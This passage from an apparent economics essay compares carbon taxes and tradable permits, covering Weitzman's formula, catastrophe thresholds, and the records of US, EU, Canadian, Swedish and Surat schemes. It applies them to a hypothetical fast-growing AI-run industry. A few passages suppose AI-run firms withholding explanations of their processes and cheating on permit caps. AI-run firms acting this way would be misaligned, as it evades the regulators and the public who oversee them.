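Yu (2024), in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the analysis with a narrower comparison group and estimated a 7.7% reduction in Swedish transport emissions. The results for Sweden as a whole were inconclusive. For Norwegian transport, the estimated reduction was 2.4%, too small to distinguish from no effect. The evidence from Swedish industry looks stronger. Martinsson and colleagues calculate that manufacturers would have emitted roughly 30% more in 2015 without carbon pricing.

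British Columbia began taxing carbon in 2008 at C$10 a tonne, raised the rate to C$30 by 2012 and used the revenue to cut other taxes. Brian Murray and Nicholas Rivers reviewed studies of the tax in 2015 and estimated that it had reduced the province's emissions by 5 to 15%.

These reductions are real but much smaller than the 60% cut in emissions from the tax in the hundred-firm example. Fast growth would also soon offset reductions of this size. If energy use doubled every year, a 10.9% cut would delay any given level of waste heat by about two months.

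In 1993, during a recession, Sweden cut industry's carbon tax to a quarter of the general rate because it feared for the country's competitiveness, and it did not fully phase out the discount until 2018. Industry in the European Union's permit market pays no carbon tax. In Critch's story, competition between countries also makes governments lenient with industry.

### How long the taxes last

Andersson found that Swedish drivers responded about three times as strongly to a change in the carbon tax as to an equal change in the price of petrol. One possible reason is that people expect a tax to stay. Andersson told the American Economic Association that "taxes often go up, but they rarely go down," although Canada and Sweden have both since lowered their carbon taxes.

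Canada charged consumers for the carbon in their fuel and paid households a rebate. The last payment to a family of four was between C$220 and C$456, depending on the province, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025). In March 2025, the cabinet set the charge to zero from 1 April through the *Regulations Amending Schedule 2 to the Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (Canada Gazette, 2025), without a new law. The cabinet also stopped requiring provinces to have a consumer carbon price, as Biller reports in *Canada cuts consumer carbon tax to zero*, and British Columbia ended its own on the same day. Large industrial emitters still had to pay. Andersen's *Canada to Remove Consumer Carbon Price Effective April 1, 2025* points out that the law behind the consumer charge remained in force, so a cabinet could restore the charge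 just as easily.

Sweden's cut was temporary. In March 2026, six months before an election, the government announced lower fuel taxes to offset price rises from the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Sweden proposes to cut fuel tax and reduce Iran war price impact* (2026). In May it proposed a deeper cut, which needed European approval because Sweden's fuel taxes were already at the European Union's minimum, according to ARY News' *Sweden to cut fuel taxes further as energy prices soar* (2026). The Swedish Tax Agency's *Excise duty on fuel* shows that the carbon tax on petrol fell from 3.27 kronor a litre to 0.87 between July and November. Parliament's finance committee rejected an extension in October, according to Moja Norwegia's *a litre of fuel in Sweden will cost 3 kronor more* (2026), and the full rate was due to return on 1 December.

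Voters felt both taxes directly. A tax on AI-run firms might be more popular, because the firms have no votes and people could share the revenue. But Canada ended its charge despite the rebate, and firms would probably pass some of the cost on to any people who still bought from them. Pigou himself doubted that politicians would get such taxes right, according to Knowledge Problem's *Pigou As Public Choice Economist, Not a Pigouvian*.

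### Taxing AI activity

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) ask what a government could tax when AI causes harm. They want such taxes to discourage harmful activity, compensate the people harmed and fund regulators, but each quantity they consider taxing leaves something out.

| What the government taxes | What the tax reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, the small units of text that a model processes | Use of AI services | Misses much of training and may push firms to build their own models |
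| Purchases of data-centre computing | Training and use | Large firms can build their own data centres |
| Electricity and water in data centres | All computing on the site | AI is hard to separate from other computing |
| Profits above a threshold | The gains of the most profitable firms | Puts no price on any particular harm |

Much of the difficulty in taxing AI is deciding what counts as AI. A firm that adapts someone else's model may or may not count as a developer, and firms can relabel their software to avoid a definition. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing quantities that are easy to observe, or treating a product as AI if the firm advertises it as AI.

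A factory heats the planet by the same amount whether a person or an AI system runs it, so to protect habitability the government could tax the energy use of every firm. The tax should also extend well beyond data centres, because most of the damage in the production web would come from mines, factories and power stations, which a tax on tokens would hardly affect.

A single tax rate on water would be wrong almost everywhere, because a litre of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one. Firms can also avoid a tax on electricity or water by moving to places with lower taxes, and Faivre and Cen recommend that governments coordinate to prevent this. A country that drove its industry abroad would lose the tax revenue without avoiding the warming, since waste heat and greenhouse gases warm the whole planet.

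Faivre and Cen also warn that firms may treat a tax as a fee and keep causing harm, which is especially worrying when the harm is irreversible. They present taxation as a complement to other rules. For the catastrophic risks of large models, they suggest taxing unusually high profits, which would raise money from the biggest developers without making any particular dangerous act more expensive.

American politicians have begun to act on some of these ideas. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. His tax could give the public a stake in the companies, and so some leverage over them, but it would not put a price on pollution.

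## Prices or quantities when there is a threshold

A government that taxes pollution sets the price firms pay per unit but learns only afterwards how much they emit. Under cap-and-trade, it sets the total by issuing a fixed number of emission permits that firms may buy and sell, and learns later what a permit costs. If the government knew exactly what emissions were worth to the firms, either policy could achieve the same result. In practice it has to guess, and a wrong guess can have severe consequences near a threshold, a level of accumulated harm beyond which damage becomes abrupt, very large or irreversible. Baumol and Oates's method of adjusting a tax by trial and error is risky there because an error may push the harm past the threshold.

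### The hundred firms with an uncertain benefit

Suppose that in Case B, where all the harm falls on people, the government has to choose a policy before it finds out whether each firm's marginal benefit is 100 − q, as before, or 140 − q. Each unit still does 60 of harm.

With a tax of 60, each firm emits 40 units if its marginal benefit is 100 − q and 80 units if it is 140 − q, so the total is either 4,000 or 8,000. With a cap of 4,000 permits, the total is 4,000 in either case, and the permit price equals the value of the last unit emitted, which is 60 or 100 respectively.

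The tax is better as long as every unit of emissions does the same harm. When emissions are worth more to the firms, the efficient level is higher, and the tax lets the firms reach it. In the high-benefit case, each firm's gain minus the harm it does is 3,200 under the tax and 2,400 under the cap, so across a hundred firms the cap loses 80,000 compared with the tax.

Now suppose a catastrophe begins once total emissions pass 6,000. The tax causes it in the high-benefit case and the cap never does, so the cap is better if the catastrophe costs more than 80,000. A tax of 80 would also avoid the catastrophe by holding emissions to 2,000 or 6,000, but only if 140 − q is the highest possible benefit. If the benefit turned out to be 180 − q, the firms would emit 10,000 units.

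### Weitzman's formula

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, compared the best tax with the best cap when a government is unsure of firms' costs. His result is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Δ is the expected advantage of the tax over the cap, in money. The variance σ² is the average squared error in the government's estimate of the marginal cost of cutting emissions. C″ is the rate at which that marginal cost rises with each further unit cut, and B″ is the rate at which the marginal benefit changes. B″ is zero if every unit of pollution does the same harm and negative if the first cuts prevent more harm than later ones, so −B″ measures how steeply marginal harm rises with pollution. The tax is better when marginal harm rises less steeply than marginal cost, and the cap is better when marginal harm rises more steeply.

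In the formula, Δ is a saving minus a loss. If cutting emissions costs x more at the margin than expected, taxed firms reduce emissions by x/C″ fewer units, whereas firms under a cap have to make the expensive cuts anyway. This flexibility saves σ²/(2C″) on average, but it also makes total pollution vary. When marginal harm rises with pollution, a surprise increase in pollution does more damage than an equal decrease prevents, and the average loss is −B″σ²/(2C″²).

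In the hundred-firm example, cutting a unit costs a firm the benefit of that unit, so C″ is 1. If the two possible benefits are equally likely, the government's best estimate of a firm's marginal benefit is 120 − q. That is either 20 too high or 20 too low, so σ² is 400. With constant harm, B″ is 0, and a tax of 60 is better by 200 per firm than the best cap for those odds, which is 6,000 units. If marginal harm instead rose by 3 with each extra unit per firm, Δ would be 400 × (−3 + 1)/2 = −400, and the cap would be better by 400 per firm.

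Weitzman illustrates steep marginal harm with an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft flights. If the government offered a price per flight, it would attract the cheapest operators but couldn't be sure of getting enough flights, and too few would be disastrous. Ordering operators to supply the flights would cost more than necessary, but it would provide the number the rescue needs.

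A cap also does better when C″ is small, because firms then respond strongly to a slightly wrong price. If each firm's marginal benefit fell by 0.1 per unit instead of 1, an error of 20 would change its emissions by 200 units instead of 20. Weitzman observed that a tax can be a disastrous choice far more often than a cap can. But his formula assumes small errors and smooth curves. For an actual threshold it gives only the direction, so the government has to compare outcomes one by one, as above.

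### Combining a price with a limit

A government can combine price and quantity controls. *Smart Cap* (Karp and Traeger, 2021) traces these hybrid systems to a 1976 proposal by Marc Roberts and Michael Spence. In the usual version, the government sets a cap but buys permits back if the price falls to a floor and sells extra ones if it rises to a ceiling. California's carbon market works partly this way.

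The table compares the options when the catastrophe begins above 6,000 units. The first figure in each pair applies if the marginal benefit is 100 − q and the second if it is 140 − q. The last column leaves out the cost of the catastrophe.

| Policy | Total emissions | Price per unit | Gain minus harm, per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 60 | 4,000 or 8,000 | 60 | 800 or 3,200 |
| Tax of 80 | 2,000 or 6,000 | 80 | 600 or 3,000 |
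| Cap of 4,000 | 4,000 | 60 or 100 | 800 or 2,400 |
| Cap of 6,000 | 6,000 | 40 or 80 | 600 or 3,000 |
| Cap of 6,000, price floor of 60 | 4,000 or 6,000 | 60 or 80 | 800 or 3,000 |

The cap with a price floor is at least as good as every other policy that avoids the catastrophe. When permits are cheap, the floor stops firms from emitting units that do more harm than good, and when permits are expensive, the cap still limits emissions. A price ceiling is dangerous near a threshold. With a ceiling of 70, firms in the high-benefit case would buy extra permits until they had emitted 7,000 units. Firms complain most when permits are expensive, so a government would be under the greatest pressure to add a ceiling in the case where it would do the most damage.

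In 2002 the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell objected that Weitzman's comparison assumes a single tax rate. They argued that a tax whose rate rises with total emissions, so that it always matches marginal harm, would do better than a fixed cap. In the example, the rate would be 60 up to 6,000 units and prohibitive beyond that. But a firm has to decide how much to emit before it knows the total. Karp and Traeger, who call this kind of tax a "smart tax", note that an agency would have to track emissions and publish them in real time.

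Their "smart cap" avoids the problem by letting the cap depend on the certificate price. The government issues a fixed number of certificates and announces in advance how many units of emissions each will cover at each market price. With constant harm of 60 per unit and 4,000 certificates, each certificate would cover its price divided by 60. In the low-benefit case, certificates trade at 60 and cover one unit each. In the high-benefit case, they trade at 120 and cover two, so firms emit 8,000 units and still pay 60 per unit. To avoid the catastrophe, the government would limit each certificate to 1.5 units, which keeps total emissions at or below 6,000. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2022) propose a related scheme, in which the government offers more permits at auction as the price rises.

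Under these designs, the government doesn't need to know firms' costs, but it still needs to know how harm rises with emissions. A smart cap set with the wrong threshold for catastrophe would let firms emit more just when emitting was most profitable.

### Harm that accumulates

In the example, harm depends on the current level of emissions. This is roughly true of waste heat, which stops when the machines stop, although the oceans would stay warm for a long time. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, describe such a pollutant with the equation

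Sₜ = (1 − δ)Sₜ₋₁ + qₜ

where Sₜ is the stock in year t, δ is the share that decays each year and qₜ is the year's emissions. The advantage of a tax in a given year then becomes

Δ = σ²(c − bΩ) / (2c²)

Like C″ earlier, c is the slope of firms' marginal cost, and b is the slope of the marginal harm done by the stock in one year. The factor Ω accounts for the harm in later years. A larger Ω favours a cap, and Ω is larger if the pollutant decays slowly, if people care more about the future, or if cost surprises persist from one year to the next so that errors accumulate.

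For carbon dioxide, Ω is about 25 in the first year on Newell and Pizer's figures. They still find that a tax has over three times the expected net benefit of a cap in that year. The slope b would have to be about 7,300 times steeper to make the two equal over one year and 360 times steeper over forty. The tax does better because the existing stock was 34 times annual emissions, so one year's mistake hardly changed it.

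Fast growth would undermine this argument. Newell and Pizer conclude that taxes are generally better when the best policy cuts emissions by less than about 40%, but they make an exception for stocks smaller than twenty times annual emissions. Doubling emissions once would lower the ratio of stock to annual emissions from 34 to about 18. If emissions doubled every year, then within a decade each year's emissions would nearly equal everything in the atmosphere from earlier years, so a mistake in one year's tax would matter a great deal.

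A distant threshold can justify a tax now and a cap later, according to Newell and Pizer, but a near one calls for an immediate cap. At Binder's growth rates, a threshold four doublings away is only four to eight years off.

Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, question the preference for taxes even at ordinary rates of growth. When an invention makes emissions cheaper to cut, firms that pay a tax respond with large cuts. But the invention will also reduce emissions in later years, so a tonne emitted today will add to a smaller stock and do less harm than expected. The efficient cut is therefore smaller than the one the tax produces. The effect is stronger when the invention spreads slowly, since most of the savings then come later. Karp and Traeger find that either caps or taxes can be better, depending on which plausible values are used.

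### Finding the threshold

Nobody knows exactly where Earth's thresholds are. The planetary boundaries, which scientists introduced in 2009, are the best-known attempt to mark a safe distance from them. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* reports that the latest annual assessment, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's Planetary Health Check (2026), places four of the seven crossed boundaries in a high-risk zone: climate change, damage to the living world, disruption of nutrient cycles, and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals. The other three, changes to land, changes to fresh water and ocean acidification, are in a zone of increasing risk, and all seven are getting worse.

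Crossing a boundary raises the risk of large and possibly irreversible change, though it does not necessarily bring immediate catastrophe, according to NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn*. The boundaries are therefore early warnings and do not mark exactly where such change would begin. That point may also move, because pressure on one boundary can worsen another, and plants and soils may absorb less carbon dioxide as the planet warms. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* reports that the scientists behind the assessment ask whether current models overestimate how much carbon dioxide land will keep absorbing. If they do, a carbon budget that looked safe would be too large.

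Suppose the threshold in the hundred-firm example is uncertain, and a catastrophe costing 200,000 is equally likely to begin anywhere between 5,000 and 7,000 units. Each unit above 5,000 adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe, or 100 of expected harm on top of the usual 60. No firm values a unit at as much as 160, so the cap should be 5,000, the cautious end of the range.

If the catastrophe could begin anywhere from 0 to 20,000, each unit would add only 10 of expected harm from the catastrophe. Total expected marginal harm would be 70 at every level of emissions, and a tax of 70 would beat any fixed cap. Complete ignorance about where the threshold lies therefore weakens the case for a cap. That case is strongest when people know that some level is safe and believe that danger begins soon above it, which is the kind of knowledge the planetary boundaries are meant to provide.

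That result depends on the size of the catastrophe. If it cost 20 million, each unit would add 1,000 of expected harm in the wide range, far more than any firm gains from a unit, so the right tax and the right cap would both amount to a ban.

Fisheries provide a case where uncertainty about nature favours a tax. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) cite later work by Weitzman on fish stocks that grow unpredictably. A quota fixes how many fish the boats take but not how many they leave. A tax can leave the desired number in the sea, because fish are harder to catch when they are scarcer, and boats stop fishing once the catch no longer covers the cost of fishing plus the tax. A cap on pollution has the same weakness as the quota, since it fixes emissions but not the state of the planet. But a tax would correct for this only if emitting became more expensive for firms as conditions got worse, which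 it would not in Case B.

### When the expected harm has no limit

A tax equal to expected harm is hard to set when the worst outcomes are extremely bad. In 2009 Weitzman showed that, under two assumptions, there is no upper limit to how much people should give up now to guard against a catastrophe whose odds they can only estimate. He called this result the "dismal theorem". The first assumption is that the probability of an outcome falls too slowly as the outcome gets worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. The second is that extra income becomes infinitely valuable as people approach having nothing.

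A fat tail can make the expected loss infinite. Suppose a loss of 1 has a probability of 1/2, a loss of 2 has a probability of 1/4, a loss of 4 has a probability of 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1/2 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the probability instead fell to a quarter of its previous value each time the loss doubled, the additions would shrink and the total would be finite. A few decades of data may not be enough to distinguish the two patterns, because both concern events that have never happened.

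An economist can get a finite answer only by limiting how bad the worst case can be, for instance by putting a value on the survival of humanity, and the result depends heavily on the value chosen. William Nordhaus, who built some of the earliest economic models of climate change, replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions. He pointed out that similar assumptions would also imply that people should spend a large share of the world's income to remove a tiny chance of an asteroid strike.

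Nordhaus's objection is a good reason not to treat every remote danger as infinitely important, but it doesn't settle what tax a government should charge when the answer depends on a guess about the tail. A physical limit avoids putting a price on extinction, though someone still has to decide how much risk the limit should allow. The stakes also depend on whether people could notice the danger and act in time, which would be harder if industry grew quickly and people had little leverage over it.

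### What AI-run industry would make harder to predict

Governments estimate firms' costs from accounts, engineers and past behaviour. AI-run firms might use processes that no person has studied, and they would have little reason to explain them if human leverage were weak. Suppose the higher of the two possible marginal benefits were 300 − q instead of 140 − q. A tax of 60 could then lead to emissions of 24,000 units. A cap would still hold emissions at 4,000 if the government could enforce it, but the permit price could reach 260. At that price, a firm that cheated would save 260 per unit under the cap, compared with 60 under the tax, so the cap would need much stronger enforcement.

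Many firms' costs might also change unexpectedly at the same time. Weitzman showed that taxes do better relative to quantity limits when many firms have independent costs, partly because the unexpected changes tend to cancel out in the total. Firms with similar technology behave more like one large firm. If most AI-run firms used the same few AI models, they might all adopt a profitable new process in the same month.

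Growth would add to the error every year. Weitzman's comparison matters only because governments cannot revise their policies continuously. In their study of taxes and caps, Karp and Traeger assume that policy changes every five years. An industry that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in that time, which could raise emissions under a fixed tax or permit prices under a cap.

New kinds of harm are a problem for both taxes and caps. In Weitzman's formula, uncertainty about harm does not by itself favor either one, because it affects both equally. The case for a cap is stronger if harm tends to be high when emissions are most valuable to firms. This could well happen in fast-growing industry, where a new process might be both unusually profitable and unusually destructive.

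Either instrument also covers only the activities the government has thought to include. Planetary Health Check gives special attention this year to novel entities, and Asianet Newsable's *7 Of Earth's 9 Safe Boundaries Are Now Breached* reports that it also warns of harm to the seabed from future deep-sea mining. A firm that had to pay for one pollutant could switch to another that was not yet covered. People could try to limit the outcome directly, for example by setting a maximum temperature or a minimum oxygen level, but they could not turn that limit into permits until they knew which activities caused the change.

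## Tradable permits and their record

A government that caps total emissions still has to divide them among firms. Equal limits waste money when some firms can cut emissions more cheaply than others, so cap-and-trade lets firms buy and sell permits to emit. Governments have tried this since the 1980s on lead, sulphur, soot and carbon dioxide. The results range from near-perfect compliance to the collapse of a market.

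### How a permit market works

The government sets a limit on total emissions for a period, often a year, and issues one permit for each unit of emissions allowed. It gives the permits to firms, auctions them, or does both. Firms then trade permits while the government measures what each firm emits. At the end of the period, every firm hands over one permit per unit emitted and pays a fine if it is short. Many programmes also allow banking, where firms save unused permits for later.

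In Case B of the hundred-firm example, the firms would not trade under a cap of 4,000, because they are identical and each would use its own 40 permits. Suppose instead that half of them have a marginal benefit of 80 − q and the other half 120 − q. With 40 permits each, the last unit is worth 40 to a low-benefit firm and 80 to a high-benefit firm. If the low-benefit firm sells a permit to the high-benefit firm for 60, each gains 20. They keep trading until the low-benefit firm emits 20 units and the high-benefit firm emits 60, when the last unit is worth 60 to both.

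The low-benefit firm has then given up 1,000 in benefits and received 1,200 for its permits. The high-benefit firm has paid 1,200 for emissions worth 1,400 to it. Each firm is 200 better off, which makes 20,000 for all hundred firms, and total emissions are still 4,000. Trading equalises the cost of the last unit cut because two firms can profit from a trade as long as their costs differ. A uniform tax of 60 would lead to the same emissions cuts, but with permits the government did not need to find the right price.

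*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) lists a 1968 work by Dales among the foundations of this theory. In 1972, David Montgomery showed that the final pattern of emissions does not depend on who gets the permits first. Some kinds of trading cost can upset this result, which *Lessons Learned from Three Decades of Experience with Cap-and-Trade* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2015) treats as central to the politics of permits. For example, if the government gave all 4,000 permits to the low-benefit firms, each would sell 60 of its 80 permits and emit 20 units. The high-benefit firms would each emit 60 units. Both groups would emit the same amounts as before, but each high-benefit firm would be 2,400 poorer.

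Politicians can therefore hand out free permits to win support without allowing more pollution. But at a price of 60, 4,000 permits are worth 240,000, which equals the harm that the remaining emissions do to people. An auction would bring that money to the public, while free permits would leave it with the firms. If people had little other income or leverage, this choice might matter more to them than the 20,000 that trading saves.

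### The first American markets

The first large trial concerned lead in petrol. In the early 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to cut lead to 10% of its original level, and from 1982 it let refiners that used less than their limit sell credits to those that used more. Each year, traded credits accounted for more than 60% of the lead that refiners added. Leaded petrol left the market faster than expected, and the programme ended in 1987 after meeting its goal. In 1985, while the programme was still running, the EPA estimated that trading reduced the cost by about 20%. An earlier EPA scheme had required officials to approve each trade in advance, which discouraged trading. Schmalensee and Stavins think dropping this rule was an important reason the lead programme succeeded.

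The best-known programme covered sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, from coal-fired power stations. A 1990 US law capped national emissions at half the 1980 level. The market opened in 1995 with the 263 most polluting generating units and grew in 2000 to about 3,200, nearly every fossil-fuel unit in the continental United States. Monitors measured emissions continuously, firms owed $2,000 for each ton they emitted without a permit, and almost every firm complied. Between 1990 and 2004, emissions fell by 36% while coal-fired generation rose by 25%.

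Trading was only part of the reason sulphur emissions fell so cheaply. The government had deregulated the railways in 1980, and lower freight rates made it cheaper to burn low-sulphur western coal in the East. Estimates of the savings from trading run from 15% to 90%, depending on which conventional rules researchers use for comparison. More than half of the savings came from banking, which let firms save permits for later use. Lawmakers wanted to protect forests and lakes from acid rain, but the greatest benefit of the cleaner air was to people's lungs.

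Schmalensee and Stavins report that new regulations, court decisions and the responses to them had virtually eliminated the permit market by 2010. The monitors still worked and firms still knew how to remove sulphur, but the legal framework that the programme depended on had changed.

Trading in nitrogen oxide permits in the eastern states began before all the rules were ready, so prices swung widely in the first year before settling in the second. Emissions fell from about 1.9 million tons in 1990 to under 500,000 in 2006, with 99% compliance. The sulphur programme had avoided this early trouble by publishing its final rules two years before it began. In a fast-growing economy, that wait would be a serious drawback, because an industry that doubled every year would be four times as large before trading began.

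The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) in Los Angeles began in 1993 and covered nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide from about 350 power stations and factories. Until 2000, the permits exceeded actual emissions by 40 to 60%, so firms had little reason to buy any for immediate use. Firms also could not save unused permits for later years, so they had no stock to cover the extra emissions when an electricity crisis in 2000 and 2001 forced some local power stations to run much harder. The price of a permit for one ton of nitrogen oxides rose from $500–1,000 to more than $60,000. The authorities suspended the programme for the affected plants, the last of which rejoined in 2007.

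One careful comparison still found that RECLAIM plants emitted about 20% less than similar plants under conventional rules. But according to the same study, the programme's effect remained controversial after 15 years of evaluations, because people disagreed about what the plants would have emitted without it. Greenstone and colleagues see this as a general difficulty with emissions markets, since the plants inside a market usually differ greatly from those outside.

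### Carbon markets in the United States

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), which nine northeastern states were running by 2015, shows how a cap can stop limiting emissions even if no one weakens it. It began in 2009 by capping power stations' carbon dioxide emissions close to their level at the time. A recession and cheap natural gas then brought emissions below the cap. The permit price fell from about $3 a ton to $1.86, the minimum allowed at auction. The states agreed to lower the cap from 2014, and the price reached $5.50 the following year.

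Schmalensee and Stavins judge that the cap had little direct effect on emissions. But the auctions had raised over $1 billion by 2015, and the states spent some of it on saving energy. Another concern was leakage, in which emissions move to places the cap does not cover. One study estimated that if the cap were fully binding, New York's power imports from Pennsylvania could cancel as much as half of the reduction.

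California's market started in 2013 and covered 85% of the state's emissions from 2015. It tries to limit leakage by giving factories free permits in proportion to their recent output, which makes it cheaper to keep production in the state. Free permits that are not tied to output would not do this, because a firm could take them and still build its next factory elsewhere. Leakage can also occur in electricity, where suppliers can rearrange their contracts so that California buys the cleaner power and its neighbours buy the dirtier power.

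California's cap fixes total emissions, but the state also requires refineries to lower the carbon content of their fuel, which the cap already covers. When refineries emit less, they need fewer permits, and other firms buy the spare ones and emit more. Unless the permit price has already fallen to its floor, the extra rule raises costs without reducing total emissions.

Something similar would happen to a conscientious AI-run firm. Suppose one firm in Case B counted harm to people as a loss and cut its emissions from 40 units to 10. Under a cap of 4,000, selling its 30 spare permits would let its rivals emit 30 units more. To help anyone, the firm would have to keep those permits unused. Under a tax, other firms' emissions do not depend on what the conscientious firm does.

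### The European Union's market

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which opened in 2005, covers about 40% of the Union's emissions. At first each country proposed its own cap, which tempted governments to be generous to their own industries, and nobody had good data on emissions. When the figures for 2005 came out, it was clear that governments had issued about 4% more permits than firms needed. The price, which had climbed above €30 a tonne, halved in one week of April 2006. Firms could not carry permits over into the next phase, so the price fell to zero in 2007.

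Giving permits away also led to complaints that electricity companies were making windfall profits. They received permits free while the price of electricity rose, though higher fuel prices explain part of that rise. In the second phase, recession brought the permit price back down from over €20 to about €10 by late 2011. European firms also used large numbers of credits from abroad, which added to the surplus of permits. They bought these credits from firms that had earned them by cutting emissions below a baseline under the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme in the Kyoto Protocol.

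Unlike a fixed cap, credits of this kind reward a firm for inflating its baseline. In Case B, a firm emits 100 units when unrestrained. If the government promised to pay it 60 for every unit it later cut below this year's level, the firm could raise this year's emissions to 110. The extra 10 units would cost it only 50 in lost profit, and the government would later pay it another 600 for cutting them.

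The European Union has since repaired much of the original design. It now sets the cap centrally, lets firms save permits for later years, and auctions a larger share of them. A reserve takes surplus permits off the market and has cancelled over three billion since 2023. In July 2026, a permit cost €78.58, according to Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026).

That article covers a proposal by the European Commission, the Union's executive, to loosen the system. Mondaq's *EU ETS Review* explains that the cap now falls each year by 4.3% of a reference level, which would bring it to zero around 2040. The Commission wants to lower the rate to 3.7% from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036. Steel and cement makers would get free permits until 2038 instead of 2034. A&O Shearman's *The Revision Of The EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) adds that the reserve would absorb surplus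 permits at half the present rate and that the Commission could buy up to 260 million credits from abroad.

Industry and several governments, including Italy's and Poland's, had complained that the system hurt competitiveness. Spain warned that a weaker system would punish firms that had already invested in cutting emissions. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, expects hundreds of millions of tonnes of additional emissions and a risk of chronic oversupply (*Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market*, 2026). The Commission replies that the old rate would go further than the EU's 2040 climate target requires. National governments and the European Parliament still have to negotiate the final version.

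Governments have already settled one related dispute, over the Commission's proposal to indefinitely stop cancelling permits in the reserve. Kefeli (2026), in *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*, reports that a provisional deal on 20 October kept the cancellations but loosened the rule by raising the level at which they begin from 400 million permits to 700 million.

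A second European market, for fuel used in buildings and road transport, is due to start in 2028. Its rules allow the release of 40 million extra permits, twice as many as the earlier rules allowed, if the price passes €45 in 2020 prices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*.

### How much carbon pricing has reduced emissions

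EEB credits the European carbon market with cutting the emissions it covers by around 50%. Emissions may have fallen that much, but recessions, cheaper renewable power and other laws also reduced them. To isolate the effect of the carbon price, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, combined 80 studies of how 21 carbon taxes and permit markets affected emissions. On average, introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by 10.4% relative to what they would have been without it. At least 17 of the schemes had a statistically significant effect. The table gives the estimates for the four schemes with the most studies.

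| Scheme | Average price per tonne (2010 US$) | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight regional markets in China | Under 8 | −13.1% |
| European Union | 20 | −7.3% |
| British Columbia (a tax) | 18 | −5.4% |
| RGGI | 3 | About −21% |

The largest reductions came with the lowest prices, but other differences between the schemes may explain this. Cutting emissions probably cost less in China, and the Chinese government's commitment may have influenced firms more than the price did. RGGI started just as shale gas was replacing coal in American power stations. Its price of $3 probably did not cause most of the reduction there, especially since Schmalensee and Stavins found that the cap was barely binding. The few studies available suggest that, within a single scheme, a higher price reduces emissions further.

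Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues rated 46% of the studies as having a medium or high risk of bias, but leaving these out hardly changed the average. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour studies that find an effect, mattered more. When they kept only the estimates with enough statistical power, about 30% of the total, the average reduction fell to 6.8%. They also found no usable studies for more than 50 schemes. The evidence from China covers regional pilots that began in 2013, not the national market that President Xi Jinping announced in 2015.

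The average cut of 7 to 10% is modest, but it reflects the caps governments chose as well as what permits can do. A market with a cap just below current emissions can deliver only a small cut. The American sulphur cap required a 50% cut, and emissions eventually fell by about half. Fewer than ten studies examine carbon prices above $30, so researchers know little about how firms behave under the severe caps that a threat to habitability would require.

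### The randomised trial in Surat

The strongest evidence that a permit market can itself reduce pollution comes from Surat, an industrial city of 7 million people in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 2019, the state's pollution regulator, together with Greenstone and colleagues, launched a market for particulates, the fine dust and soot from factory chimneys. They randomly assigned 162 coal-burning plants to the market and left 156 similar plants under the existing rules. Any later difference between the groups should therefore be due to the market or to chance.

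Under the old rules, inspectors visited occasionally and measured the concentration of dust in the smoke. About a third of plants broke the limit. For the trial, all plants in both groups had to install monitors that recorded emissions continuously. Plants in the market received 80% of the permits free and could buy the rest at weekly auctions. They also paid a deposit, typically 200,000 rupees. If a plant ended a period of four to six weeks without enough permits, the regulator deducted a fine at twice the maximum permit price from the deposit, and the plant had to top it up.

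The regulator fined a couple of plants after the first period, which showed that it would enforce the rules. Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, and their emissions were 20 to 30% lower than those of plants outside it. Greenstone and colleagues used the plants' bids to estimate what each would pay to avoid cutting emissions, and calculated that the market lowered the variable costs of cutting pollution by 11% for the same level of emissions. They estimated that the lives saved were worth at least 25 times the cost.

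Trading alone did not produce the drop in emissions. The first cap, 280 tons a month, was stricter in practice than the old rules, and the regulator lowered it in steps to 170 tons when permits proved cheap. The trial therefore tested trading, a tighter limit and firmer penalties together. It also ran for only about a year in total, with a long break for the pandemic. The regulator had promised to sell unlimited permits at a ceiling of 100 rupees per kilogram, so emissions could have exceeded the cap if prices had risen that high. Bids averaged only about 13 rupees in the first period, and the trial never seriously tested the promise.

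An earlier trial in the same programme found that the monitors on their own had no effect on emissions. Existing law allowed penalties based only on samples that inspectors took in person, so plants could ignore the monitors' readings. Monitoring began to affect emissions once plants could lose money because of those readings.

Gujarat is setting up a second emissions market in Ahmedabad, and neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

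### The conditions behind success, tested on AI-run industry

The successful programmes covered a manageable number of large sources, measured them continuously and punished violations automatically. Firms already knew how to cut the pollution, and the government kept the cap constant or tightened it.

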